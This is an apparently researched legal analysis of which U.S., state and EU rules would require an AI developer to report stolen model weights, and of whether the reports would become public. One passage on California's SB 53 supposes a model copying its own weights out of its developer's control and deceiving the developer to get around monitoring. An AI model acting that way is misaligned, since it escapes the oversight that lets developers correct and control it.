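The answers depend mainly on where the thief stole the weights from. The table assumes the developer is a covered entity under CIRCIA, the final rule follows the proposal, and any defense agreement contains the DFARS clause or an equivalent duty.

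| Where the weights were | Report to the Defense Department? | Report to CISA? | When does the clock start if there is only unusual traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Commercial training cluster with no defense data | No, because it is not a covered contractor information system | Yes, because the theft is a substantial loss of confidentiality | CIRCIA: when technical staff reasonably believe someone copied the weights or had serious unauthorized access |
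| B: Contractor's unclassified system, with a model adapted using defense data | Yes, if the data is covered defense information | Yes, for the same reason as in case A | DFARS: possibly at the alert. CIRCIA: on reasonable belief, which may come later |
| C: Cloud provider that hosts the weights | No for purely commercial weights; yes if the hosted system holds covered defense information | Yes, because the theft gave someone access to nonpublic information through a compromised provider | CIRCIA: when the developer itself has a reasonable belief. DFARS: unsettled if only the provider knows |
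| D: Classified network | No under the DFARS clause, which covers unclassified systems; separate rules apply | Unsettled, because the proposal does not clearly address classified systems | Separate rules: on suspected compromise. CIRCIA: unsettled |

### Case A: a commercial training cluster

Suppose an intruder copies an unreleased model from the cluster where a developer trained it. The cluster holds no defense data, and the developer keeps its defense work on a separate network.

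The developer would not have to report this theft under the DFARS clause. The cluster does not process, store or transmit covered defense information, so it is not a "covered contractor information system".

If the developer also supplies the same model to the military, the Defense Department could argue that the weights are themselves covered defense information because the company uses them in support of a defense agreement. The weights would still have to be a protected type of information, such as controlled technical information with a military use. A general-purpose model has military uses, but so do many commercial products, and the government would also have to control the release of the weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required export licenses for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it announced that May that it would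 not enforce the rule. Without a control of this kind, the Defense Department's argument is weak.

If the intruder took over a server that manages passwords for both networks, the incident might also affect the system used for defense work. The developer would then have to check that system for signs of compromise and might have to report the incident, even though the stolen weights had nothing to do with the military.

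A developer with no duty to report the theft can still tell the department voluntarily. The Code of Federal Regulations encourages contractors to share information about incidents that do not compromise covered defense information, because the information may help the department understand threats to other companies.

Under CIRCIA, the developer would probably have to report the theft. Copying the weights would be a substantial loss of confidentiality, even though the developer's service would keep running, because the weights of a leading model are extremely valuable and very large. CIRCIA's proposed rule covers all of a covered entity's systems, as Fein and colleagues explain, so the developer could not avoid reporting by arguing that a training cluster is not critical infrastructure.

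It is less clear whether a developer would have to report some thefts. Developers often split a large model into many files, and a thief who got only a few of them might be unable to run it. The loss could still be substantial, since the files might reveal how the model works and the intruder might come back for the rest. Copying weights the developer had already published would reveal nothing new, although the developer might still have to report the break-in.

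The thief could also be an employee. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with uploading the company's AI trade secrets to a personal account. An employee who is allowed to use weights at work has no lawful authority to take them to a competitor, so the theft would probably count under CIRCIA too. It may be harder to notice because the employee's access to the files would look normal.

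If the logs show only unusual traffic, the DFARS reporting period does not begin. The CIRCIA reporting period begins when the developer's technical staff reasonably believe that someone copied the weights or had serious unauthorized access to the cluster. A transfer the size of the weights with no innocent explanation would probably be enough.

### Case B: a model adapted with defense data

Suppose a developer retrains a model on controlled maintenance manuals for military aircraft so that it can answer mechanics' questions. The developer does this on its own unclassified servers, and an intruder copies the retrained weights.

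The developer would have to report the theft to the Defense Department. The manuals are covered defense information, so the servers that hold them are a covered contractor information system. An incident that affects the system is reportable whether or not the weights themselves are protected.

Whether the weights are covered defense information matters if the developer deletes the manuals or moves the adapted model to an ordinary commercial cluster. If they are, the new cluster becomes a covered system; if they aren't, a theft from it is the same as case A.

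There is a good argument that the weights are covered, because the Department of Defense includes data sets, technical reports and software code among its examples of technical information, and the developer produced these weights for a military purpose. Models can also memorize parts of their training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) showed this by recovering passages of training text, including people's contact details, from OpenAI's GPT-2. A thief might be able to recover parts of the manuals in the same way.

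On the other hand, weights are a list of numbers and don't resemble a manual, and a model may retain little of any particular document. The adapted weights would be easier to classify if the agreement said how to treat them. If it doesn't, the safest course is to protect them like the data used to adapt them.

The developer would also have to report to CISA, for the same reason as in case A. Unless CISA and the Defense Department agree to share reports, the developer would have to file with both. The proposal's criterion for defense contractors cites the DFARS clause by number, so it might not cover a developer whose duty to report comes from an other transaction agreement. This would rarely matter, because the developer would be a covered entity anyway as a federal technology supplier.

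The two deadlines could fall on different days. Suppose an alert at 9 a.m. on Monday shows a large transfer from the server with the adapted model. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, engineers find that the transfer matches the size of the weights and that no employee authorized it. A cautious contractor would report to the Defense Department by 9 a.m. on Thursday, while its report to CISA would be due by 5 p.m. on Friday. CISA could object that the engineers should have reached their conclusion on Monday, because the agency expects the preliminary analysis to take only hours.

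The contractor could submit incomplete information by Thursday. On its reporting website, the department asks for as much of the required detail as the contractor can obtain within 72 hours.

### Case C: weights held by a cloud provider

Most developers rent at least some of their computing power, and some let cloud companies offer their models to customers. Someone who breaks into a cloud provider could therefore copy weights without entering the developer's network.

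Under the DFARS clause, whether a developer must report stolen weights again depends on covered defense information. A covered contractor information system can include servers that another company runs for the contractor, so rented servers count if they hold such information. If they hold only commercial weights, the developer has nothing to report under the clause.

If the servers hold covered defense information, the developer's contract with the provider should specify which of them will file the report. A report from the provider may not satisfy the developer's own duty, because the clause places that duty on the contractor.

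The DFARS clause on cloud services could apply if the developer or the provider is selling an online service to the Department of Defense. The department's *Cyber DFARS FAQs* (2020) deals separately with cloud services that store data on the department's behalf. Because the cloud clause covers every incident related to the service, a theft of weights from the servers that run the model for military users would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the theft of an identical copy from another customer's servers would be "related" to the military service.

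The answer is clearer under CIRCIA. The developer would have to report because the intruder got in through a compromised cloud provider, even if the developer did not yet know how much the intruder had copied. The provider would probably have to file its own report if it is also a covered entity, as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be. It could also file on the developer's behalf.

Many thefts from the cloud do not involve a break-in at the provider. In 2024, criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, a data storage company, by logging in with the customers' stolen passwords. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's systems. If a thief obtained weights this way, the rule on compromised providers would probably not apply, but the developer would still have to report the theft because it would be a substantial loss of confidentiality.

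The provider may notice unusual traffic before the developer does. CIRCIA's reporting period starts when the covered entity itself reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the provider's suspicion would not start the developer's reporting period until the developer learned enough to form the same belief. The DFARS clause refers to what "the contractor" discovers, but the department might argue that a provider operating a covered system for the contractor discovers incidents on its behalf. Fein and colleagues advise companies to require prompt notice in their contracts with providers. Without such a term, a developer could learn of a theft weeks later and still report on time under CIRCIA.

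### Case D: weights on a classified network

The DFARS clause does not cover classified systems, because it defines a covered contractor information system as unclassified. When the Department of Defense revised its reporting regulation, it explained that incidents involving classified information on contractors' classified systems would follow the National Industrial Security Program, the government's rules for companies that handle classified information.

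Those rules require a cleared contractor to report a cyber incident on its classified system to the department immediately. They also implement the duty in section 393 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which is not limited to unclassified networks. A developer with classified systems could therefore have to report case D to the department even though the DFARS clause does not apply.

Much depends on who operates the network. The May 2026 agreements put models on the department's classified cloud systems (Impact Levels 6 and 7). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also describes deploying its models in classified environments. If an intruder copied weights from a network the department operates, the department would probably find out before the developer did. It might not tell the developer much, since the details of the break-in could be classified.

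The developer would still have an urgent interest in knowing about the theft. Installing a general-purpose model on a classified network does not make the model classified, and the same weights may run the developer's commercial service, in which case the thief would have a copy of the commercial model. But the government would probably classify a model retrained on classified documents, because its weights could reveal what the documents contained.

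It is unsettled whether the developer would also have to report to CISA. If the stolen copy was on the government's own network, the developer could argue that the incident did not affect its own information system. If the copy was on the developer's classified system, the theft seems to meet the proposal's definition of a substantial cyber incident. CISA's form would include a question about whether an affected system contains classified information. But the developer could not lawfully enter classified details on an ordinary website, so it would need either a secure way to report or guidance that its report to the Defense Department is enough.

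The industrial security rules have the lowest threshold for reporting unusual traffic, because contractors must report suspected as well as confirmed compromises of classified information. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so a large unexplained transfer to an outside address would be alarming in itself. The developer should report it immediately, before finding out whether the data included weights. If CIRCIA also applies, its 72-hour reporting period could begin later.

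## What other reports would the same theft require, and would any be public?

A developer that reported stolen weights to CISA might also have to tell its investors and the European Union's AI Office. Only the report to investors would be public, and only companies with publicly registered securities owe it. State laws written for AI companies would add little. California's law requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, and New York's amended law probably does the same.

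### Do the federal reports replace other duties?

Neither federal regime excuses a developer from its other reporting duties. Under paragraph (l) of the Department of Defense clause, a report to the department "in no way abrogates" the contractor's responsibility to make other cyber incident reports that its contract or federal statutes and regulations require.

The paragraph doesn't mention state law, foreign law or promises to private customers. A contractor would have only a weak argument that the clause therefore replaces those duties, because preserving some duties doesn't cancel the others, and a company can easily comply with both the clause and a state reporting law.

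CIRCIA overrides state open-records laws, but not state laws that require companies to report incidents. Its exception for similar reports doesn't excuse companies from other reports either, because it only lets a report to another federal agency replace the one to CISA.

CIRCIA allows a company to speak publicly about its breach but does not protect those statements. Shareholders who sue a developer can quote its press release in court, even though they cannot use its report to CISA.

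The other reporting duties are easiest to compare in case A. There, an intruder copies an unreleased model from a commercial training cluster, and the developer probably has to report to CISA but not to the Defense Department.

### The report to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a public filing for material cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between regular financial reports. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company.

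The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, however long ago the theft took place. The company must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so it can't avoid filing by leaving the question open. A genuine investigation could still take weeks.

The theft of a leading model would probably be material to a company that mainly sells access to its models. A rival could use the weights to offer a similar service without paying for the training. Customers might also doubt that the company could protect their data. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it told companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitiveness as well as immediate costs.

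The company could reply that it still has the model and that its service never stopped. The thief might be a government that would never sell access to a copy, and developers replace their best models so often that stolen weights soon lose much of their commercial value. These arguments are stronger for a company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, which takes in more than $100 billion a quarter, mostly from advertising. A theft that threatened a smaller developer's whole business might have little effect on Alphabet's shares.

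The public might not hear about a theft that matters a great deal to national security, because materiality depends on what matters to investors. They may care little about a foreign military's use of a model if it doesn't affect the company's sales.

If a developer wrongly decided that a theft was immaterial, the SEC might never find out. The SEC could not base an enforcement action solely on the report to CISA, so it would need another source, such as a whistleblower or the company's answers to the SEC's questions.

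### How much a filing would reveal

A filing under Item 1.05 would not necessarily mention model weights. The SEC's original proposal would have required companies to state whether an intruder had stolen data, but the final rule dropped this requirement. Companies may also leave out technical details that would hinder their response. A developer might try to write only that an outsider had obtained "certain proprietary information".

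Vague wording is risky because companies must not mislead investors. In October 2024 the SEC accused Mimecast, an email security company, of playing down a breach by failing to describe the nature of the code that hackers had stolen. Mimecast agreed to pay $990,000 without admitting or denying the findings. A developer that described its most valuable weights as "certain files" could face a similar accusation. The SEC may now be less inclined to bring such cases, since in November 2025 it dropped a lawsuit against SolarWinds over the company's statements about its security.

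More details may come out later. If a company lacks some of the required information when it first files, it must amend the filing within four business days of obtaining it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a seller of SEC filing data, gives the example of River Financial Corp, which reported an incident on 25 June 2026 and amended its filing three times.

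Companies can also announce an incident before deciding whether it is material, usually under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events, which has no four-day deadline. In 2026 Upbound Group used it for incidents it considered immaterial and promised to reassess them if the facts changed. Greenberg Traurig found that companies were increasingly using Item 8.01 for such incidents. A developer might do the same if it expected news of a theft to leak.

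Microsoft went further in January 2024, filing under Item 1.05 after Russian state hackers broke into its executives' email, even though it had not decided that the incident was material. In March it amended the filing to disclose that the hackers had accessed some of its source code. Investors therefore learned about the intrusion while it was still going on.

The Attorney General can delay a filing under Item 1.05 by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

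### Which AI developers must file

Several of the largest developers, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, already had to file with the SEC before 2026. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November, and its shares began trading the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Since then, Anthropic has also had to disclose material cyber incidents on Form 8-K. Its special voting structure, which gives a company owned by its founders just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters, does not change this duty.

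Going public also creates a duty to disclose important earlier events. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, includes a section on the risks of buying its shares. Investors could sue a company that knew about a material theft of weights and left it out of such a document. A company therefore has a reason to investigate suspicious traffic before it sells shares.

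OpenAI is at an earlier stage of going public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had submitted preliminary documents to the SEC. A confidential submission does not create a duty to file under Item 1.05, which begins when a registration statement takes effect. Until then, OpenAI could suffer a serious theft without having to tell the public through the SEC.

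Startups such as Reflection are in the same position if they raise money only from private investors. Their investment terms may require them to tell those investors about a theft, but such notices are normally confidential.

### Will the securities rule last?

Item 1.05 was still in use in mid-2026, but banking groups want the SEC to repeal it. In their latest request, made in April, five associations urged the SEC to rescind both the rule and a separate requirement that companies describe how they manage cyber risks (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). If the SEC kept the requirements, the associations wanted it to narrow them and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity.

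The letter responded to a request for comments from SEC Chair Paul Atkins, so the SEC was at least reviewing its disclosure rules. The SEC had also received a petition for the same repeal. According to the SEC's title for it, the petition also covers Form 6-K, which foreign companies listed in the United States use to report material cyber incidents. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) also asks the SEC to give foreign companies the same relief as US ones.

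After repeal, companies would still have to avoid misleading statements to investors in their regular reports, and a theft that seriously hurt the business would probably have to appear there eventually. But investors might wait months for a quarterly or annual report, and a company would have more freedom to describe the theft in general terms.

### California's death-or-injury test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers unauthorized access to model weights, changes to them and copying them out, but a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

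Case A would not be reportable in California because the intruder copies the weights and nobody is hurt, at least at first. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, changes to the bill included narrowing some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm".

The test makes the law a poor way to learn about thefts early. Suppose a criminal group uses a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers a year after the theft, and a patient dies. The developer would then have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering the incident. But it might never learn that its model was involved, since the attackers would be running the model on their own computers and the hospital might not know which model they used.

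SB 53 also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This does not close the gap, because the event must already be a critical safety incident. A developer that learned a terrorist group had stolen its weights would have good reason to call the police at once, but this provision would not clearly require it to.

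The law has another category for harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a model that does something dangerous, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A human thief copying the files doesn't meet that condition, even though property can be intangible and a leading model might be worth that much. A fall in the developer's share price wouldn't count as lost property, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

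The answer could change if the model copied its own weights out of the developer's control. That might count as evading control, although the developer could argue that it had lost no property because it still had the original. The incident could also be reportable, even without death or injury, if the model deceived the developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

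SB 53 covers some developers that CIRCIA might not. Its reporting duty applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, even if the developer has no revenue. A well-funded lab without a product could therefore have to report in California while counting as a small business under CIRCIA's proposed size test.

### Who can see a California report

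Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The exemption does not mention urgent warnings to other authorities. If a developer warned a police department instead, the department would need another exemption, such as the one for investigation records, to withhold the warning.

The office or the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Unlike CIRCIA, the law does not list permitted uses for the reports.

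From January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report that anonymizes and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies train models large enough to fall under the law, so readers may be able to guess which one a report describes. A theft like case A would not appear unless the developer chose to report it.

### Could a report to CISA replace California's?

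California can let developers follow a federal reporting rule in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services must first adopt a regulation designating the federal law, regulation or guidance. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk from AI. It does not have to require developers to report to California.

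A developer that wants to use this option must tell the office. If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it also violates California law. The state could therefore still punish a developer for failing to report to the federal government.

CIRCIA is a poor fit for reporting AI incidents in general. It would cover more thefts of weights than SB 53 does, but Congress wrote it to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Without a break-in, it does not require a report when a model deceives its developer or causes injuries. The DFARS clause is a worse fit because it binds only contractors. The proposed federal AI incident law would fit better if Congress passed it.

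California could designate CIRCIA only for stolen weights, because SB 53 treats a developer as compliant "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. But the office would still have to find that CIRCIA was intended to address catastrophic AI risk, and that finding would be hard to justify. In case A, there would also be no California report to replace.

### New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California usually allows 15 days.

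The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more thefts. It counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that test, a developer might have had to report case A before anyone was hurt, especially if the thief seemed to be a hostile government.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act adopts much of California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a theft that injures nobody is probably no longer reportable. New York's shorter deadline would then matter only after a theft had led to serious harm.

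Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is similar to the other two laws, and whether it covers case A depends on whether it also requires death or injury. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits. An auditor who examined a developer's security might learn of a theft that the developer had not reported to any state.

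### The European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, has the reporting duty that best fits stolen weights. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their most capable models, and the code names the exfiltration of model weights as an example.

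The developer must send its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting duty, and Meta refused to sign.

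A developer that hasn't signed the code must still report serious incidents under the AI Act without undue delay. But the act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Meta could argue that copying weights causes none of these. The AI Office might answer that the theft of such a valuable asset is serious harm to property. The code avoids this dispute for its signatories.

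In Case A, the duty to report is also less certain because the stolen model is unreleased. The AI Act regulates developers that put models on the European market, so a developer might argue that it has no obligations for a model it has not offered there. However, under the code, signatories should protect a model's weights throughout its life, including before release. The argument for reporting is strongest if the developer already planned to sell the model in Europe.

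The AI Office would not publish the report. The AI Act requires the office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. EU institutions may refuse a request for documents if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The public-interest exception makes this protection less certain than CIRCIA's complete exemption from FOIA.

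### Personal data and customers

State breach-notification laws would probably not apply to the weights alone, because they typically cover a person's name together with sensitive details such as a Social Security number. A model may have memorized some such details, but a state would have trouble treating a file of numbers as a record about a particular person.

European law is less clear. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If people could extract personal data from the stolen model, the developer might have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the theft was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

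State breach notification laws matter more if the intruder also took training data or users' conversations. California and New York require companies to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering such a breach. California's Attorney General posts notices online for breaches that affect more than 500 residents. The notice would describe the personal information involved, but it might not mention the weights.

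Business contracts often require a developer to tell customers promptly about a breach of the customers' data. In case A, most customers would have no right to notice because the stolen model belongs to the developer. A customer that had paid for a customized model might have that right if the intruder took that model too. These notices are usually confidential, but a developer that had to send hundreds of them could not count on keeping the theft secret.

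### One calendar for the whole theft

Suppose CIRCIA's reporting duties are in force and, at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, the developer's engineers conclude that someone has copied the weights. The table shows when each report would be due. Illinois law would add another deadline if it covers thefts that injure nobody.

| Deadline | Recipient | Due in case A? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority, under California's 24-hour rule | No | No duty to publish |
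| Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. | CISA | Yes | No |
| Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. | Defense Department | No, because the cluster holds no covered defense information | No, though FOIA protection is less certain |
| Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York State | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | No duty for the developer to publish |
| Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. | European data protection authority | Only if the theft exposes personal data and may put people at risk | Usually not |
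| Friday, 5 March, at the earliest | SEC | Yes, if the developer has registered securities and the theft is material | Yes |
| Saturday, 6 March | EU AI Office | Probably, if the developer signed the code and the AI Act covers the model | No |
| Tuesday, 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | No, because nobody was hurt | No |
| Wednesday, 31 March | Affected residents of California and New York | Only if the intruder took certain personal information | Often |
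| Set by each contract | Business customers | Only if the contract covers this kind of theft | Usually not |

The SEC's date is the least certain. The table assumes that the developer decides on 1 March that the theft is material. If the developer decides on 15 March instead, the filing is due on 19 March, two weeks after CISA should have received its report.

The developer would also have to give the government and investors consistent accounts of the theft. On 4 March it might tell CISA that it suspects a foreign government and doesn't know how much the intruder copied. If it told investors the next day that the theft was limited, and they later sued, they could use the engineers' messages from that week to contradict it.

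### When the public would find out

The public's chance of learning about the theft depends mainly on how the developer raises money. If Anthropic lost its best model on 1 March, it would have to file a public report once it decided the loss was material. If OpenAI suffered the same theft before its registration took effect, it would have to send CISA, and probably the AI Office, the same reports as Anthropic, but no duty triggered by the stolen weights alone would require it to tell the public.

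A theft from a private developer might still produce some public evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. If a theft led OpenAI to make a material change to its framework, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It could remove details to protect its security or trade secrets, but would normally have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why.

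SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. After a theft, a developer could decline to discuss its security, but it would risk violating this rule if it kept telling the public that its weights had never been stolen.

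## Do companies report when confidentiality is promised?

Promises of confidentiality have not been enough to make defense contractors report fully or on time. Government auditors estimate that about half of contractors' mandatory reports reached the Defense Department late, and nobody knows how many incidents contractors never reported. There is much less evidence about AI developers. In the best-known case, OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about a 2023 break-in.

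### The Senate's 2014 inquiry

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* compared what the military command knew about break-ins at its contractors with what the contractors and investigators knew. In the year from June 2012, the committee found about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events aimed at the contractors. At least 20 were successful intrusions by "advanced persistent threats", meaning sophisticated hackers who often work for governments. Investigators attributed all of these intrusions to China, but Transportation Command knew of only two of them.

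The command had included a reporting clause in its contracts since 2010, and more than 80 companies were subject to it. By August 2013 they had sent the command two reports. The two companies that sent them told the committee that the clause had not required them to report these intrusions. One, an airline, said it had reported out of caution.

The committee asked 11 contractors about intrusions in the first half of 2013 to find out how companies were applying the clause. Eight knew of none. The other three identified 32, including one from that August. Investigators linked 11 of the 32 to China, and the command knew of one of those 11.

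One contractor had suffered 24 of the intrusions, but its contract included the reporting clause only as an option, which the command had never exercised. Another contractor believed the clause covered only one network, which a subcontractor ran. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee read it the way the command had intended.

The committee therefore blamed the missing reports more on unclear and narrow reporting duties than on fear of publicity. But it relied partly on the companies' own explanations, and a company that hadn't reported an incident in order to protect its business would have had good reason to say it had misunderstood the rules.

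Some contractors had reported intrusions to a different part of the government, the Defense Cyber Crime Center, which ran a voluntary program that normally kept the names of reporting companies confidential. Through the program, the center learned of 10 successful intrusions at six of the command's contractors, but the command knew of only one of them. The program's rules allowed the center to name victims when national security was at stake, but the command had not asked it to. The command did not give the FBI a list of its contractors until January 2014, when the inquiry was almost finished.

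So confidential reporting did produce information, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. Reporting was also sometimes slow. The contractor that misread the clause took between four and nearly seven months to tell the center about its four intrusions.

The committee also found that the clause left out important networks, because it covered only systems that held or carried the department's information. Airlines that flew few or no military flights in 2011 accounted for more than half of the long-range passenger capacity, by value, that airlines had pledged for emergencies. An intruder could stay in their commercial systems for years without the airlines having to report it. Congress later required companies critical to military transport to report incidents on any of their networks. In July 2015 Transportation Command's leaders told the committee that the command's security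 had improved, according to FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* (2015).

### Late and incomplete reports

The best evidence on the DFARS clause comes from *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It draws on a random sample of the mandatory reports that contractors filed between 2015 and 2021, and on two group discussions with defense companies. Its estimates have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points.

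| What GAO found | Estimated share of mandatory reports |
|---|---|
| Arrived more than 4 days after discovery | 51% |
| Arrived more than 20 days after discovery | 20% |
| Did not say whether the attack had succeeded, because the outcome was unknown | 55% |
| Did not say whether the incident affected covered defense information, because this was unknown | 21% |
| Gave no clear answer about which military programs were involved | 20% |
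| Had a follow-up report | 11% |

GAO counted reports as late from four days instead of three because the records did not give the hour of discovery. The true share of late reports could therefore be slightly higher.

Missing details are less worrying than missed deadlines, since after three days a company may still not know what an intruder did. Contractors told GAO the deadline was reasonable for a first report, but that they had little information by then. The low number of follow-up reports is harder to excuse. Officials at the Cyber Crime Center said getting more information from companies took a lot of work, and that some companies did not respond.

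The wording of the clause also let companies wait to report. Some treated an incident as "discovered" only after an internal review had confirmed it, which could delay a report by several weeks. During the SolarWinds attack, several contractors found the malicious software on their systems but didn't report it because they had not seen it run or take any data. The clause covers "potentially adverse" effects, so the department could reasonably have expected those reports.

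The center cannot enforce the deadline. The contracting officer who manages the company's contract is responsible for that, but may learn of an incident only from the late report.

The department agreed to encourage faster and fuller reporting. It began briefing contractors on the subject in May 2023 and has offered eligible companies free security services. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented based on these actions, but did not publish a new estimate of how many reports were late.

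Two later audits looked at related problems, but neither measured how often contractors fail to report a breach. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that the agency overseeing cleared contractors documented more than 800 security violations in fiscal year 2025. These include any serious lapse in protecting classified information, so the figure is not a count of cyber incidents. Shaw's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* describes a 2025 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general, which found weaknesses in how the department authorizes the outside firms that assess contractors' security.

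### How many reports contractors file

The Cyber Crime Center received just over 1,500 mandatory reports from September 2015, when the expanded duty began, through 2021, or about 240 a year. If the clause covers the 72,000 contractors that CISA has counted, that is roughly one report a year for every 300 contractors.

That rate looks low for an industry that foreign intelligence services target constantly, but it doesn't prove that contractors are hiding incidents. Many are small and may hold very little covered defense information. Others may have had intrusions they never noticed.

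The Department of Defense's 2026 estimate of 16,223 submissions a year from 1,971 organizations includes paperwork other than incident reports, such as bidders' statements about cloud services, so it does not necessarily mean that companies report far more incidents.

Older estimates suggest that the cloud statements make up nearly all of the total. The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing* (2022) cut the estimate for these statements from 34,684 to 16,108 a year. An earlier department notice estimated 34,974 submissions a year in all. If that total included the 34,684 cloud statements, about 290 submissions were left for everything else, including breach reports. This is close to the average of 240 reports a year that GAO's figures imply.

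Contractors also sent the center 4,371 voluntary reports from 2015 to 2021, nearly three times as many as the mandatory ones. The Department of Defense treats voluntary reports separately, and estimates in one notice that 111 organizations make 555 of them a year.

Confidentiality may be one reason for the larger number. Participants in the voluntary program share information anonymously unless they choose otherwise, according to *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a presentation by Kalka, the official who runs the program. But voluntary reports describe activity below the threshold for mandatory reporting, and minor incidents are more common and less embarrassing than serious ones. The numbers therefore can't show how much anonymity encourages companies to report.

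More recent figures are scarce. Kalka's slides list "increased reporting" and "increased severity" among the trends in early 2026, without numbers. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DC3 Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 1,296 threat reports and similar products that the center sent out, but not the incident reports it received.

Outsiders usually learn of a contractor's breach only if another law makes it public. *How Many DIB Cyber Incidents Go Unreported*, a blog post by Redspin, which sells security assessments, gives the example of IEH Corporation. An employee entered a password on a fake login page, and an intruder got into a mailbox that may have contained export-controlled technical information. IEH said it had no evidence of theft. The public knows about the incident because IEH described it in an SEC filing.

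Electric utilities report even less under their own mandatory standard. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), utilities filed sixteen reports in its first four years, and none described an incident serious enough to meet the standard's main definition. The consultancy says some utilities disclose only what the rules require, partly because they worry about where sensitive details will end up. A high reporting threshold could also explain much of the low count.

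### Reasons to stay quiet, and reasons to report

A defense contractor that reports a breach may face the greatest risk from its own customer, because the officials who manage its contracts receive a copy of the report. The Department of Defense rule stops them from treating the report alone as proof of poor security, but a company may still fear losing the next contract.

Any questions they ask about its security could also lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department started the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 to bring such cases against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. The Defense Department's inspector general supported five of the Justice Department's investigations and then published a report on the weaknesses they had in common, according to HSToday's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity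 Compliance*.

The MORSECORP settlement shows what investigators look for. In 2021 the company gave itself a security score of 104 out of a possible 110. The next year, a consultant it had hired put the score at minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had used an internal system without the required protections on 29 defense contracts.

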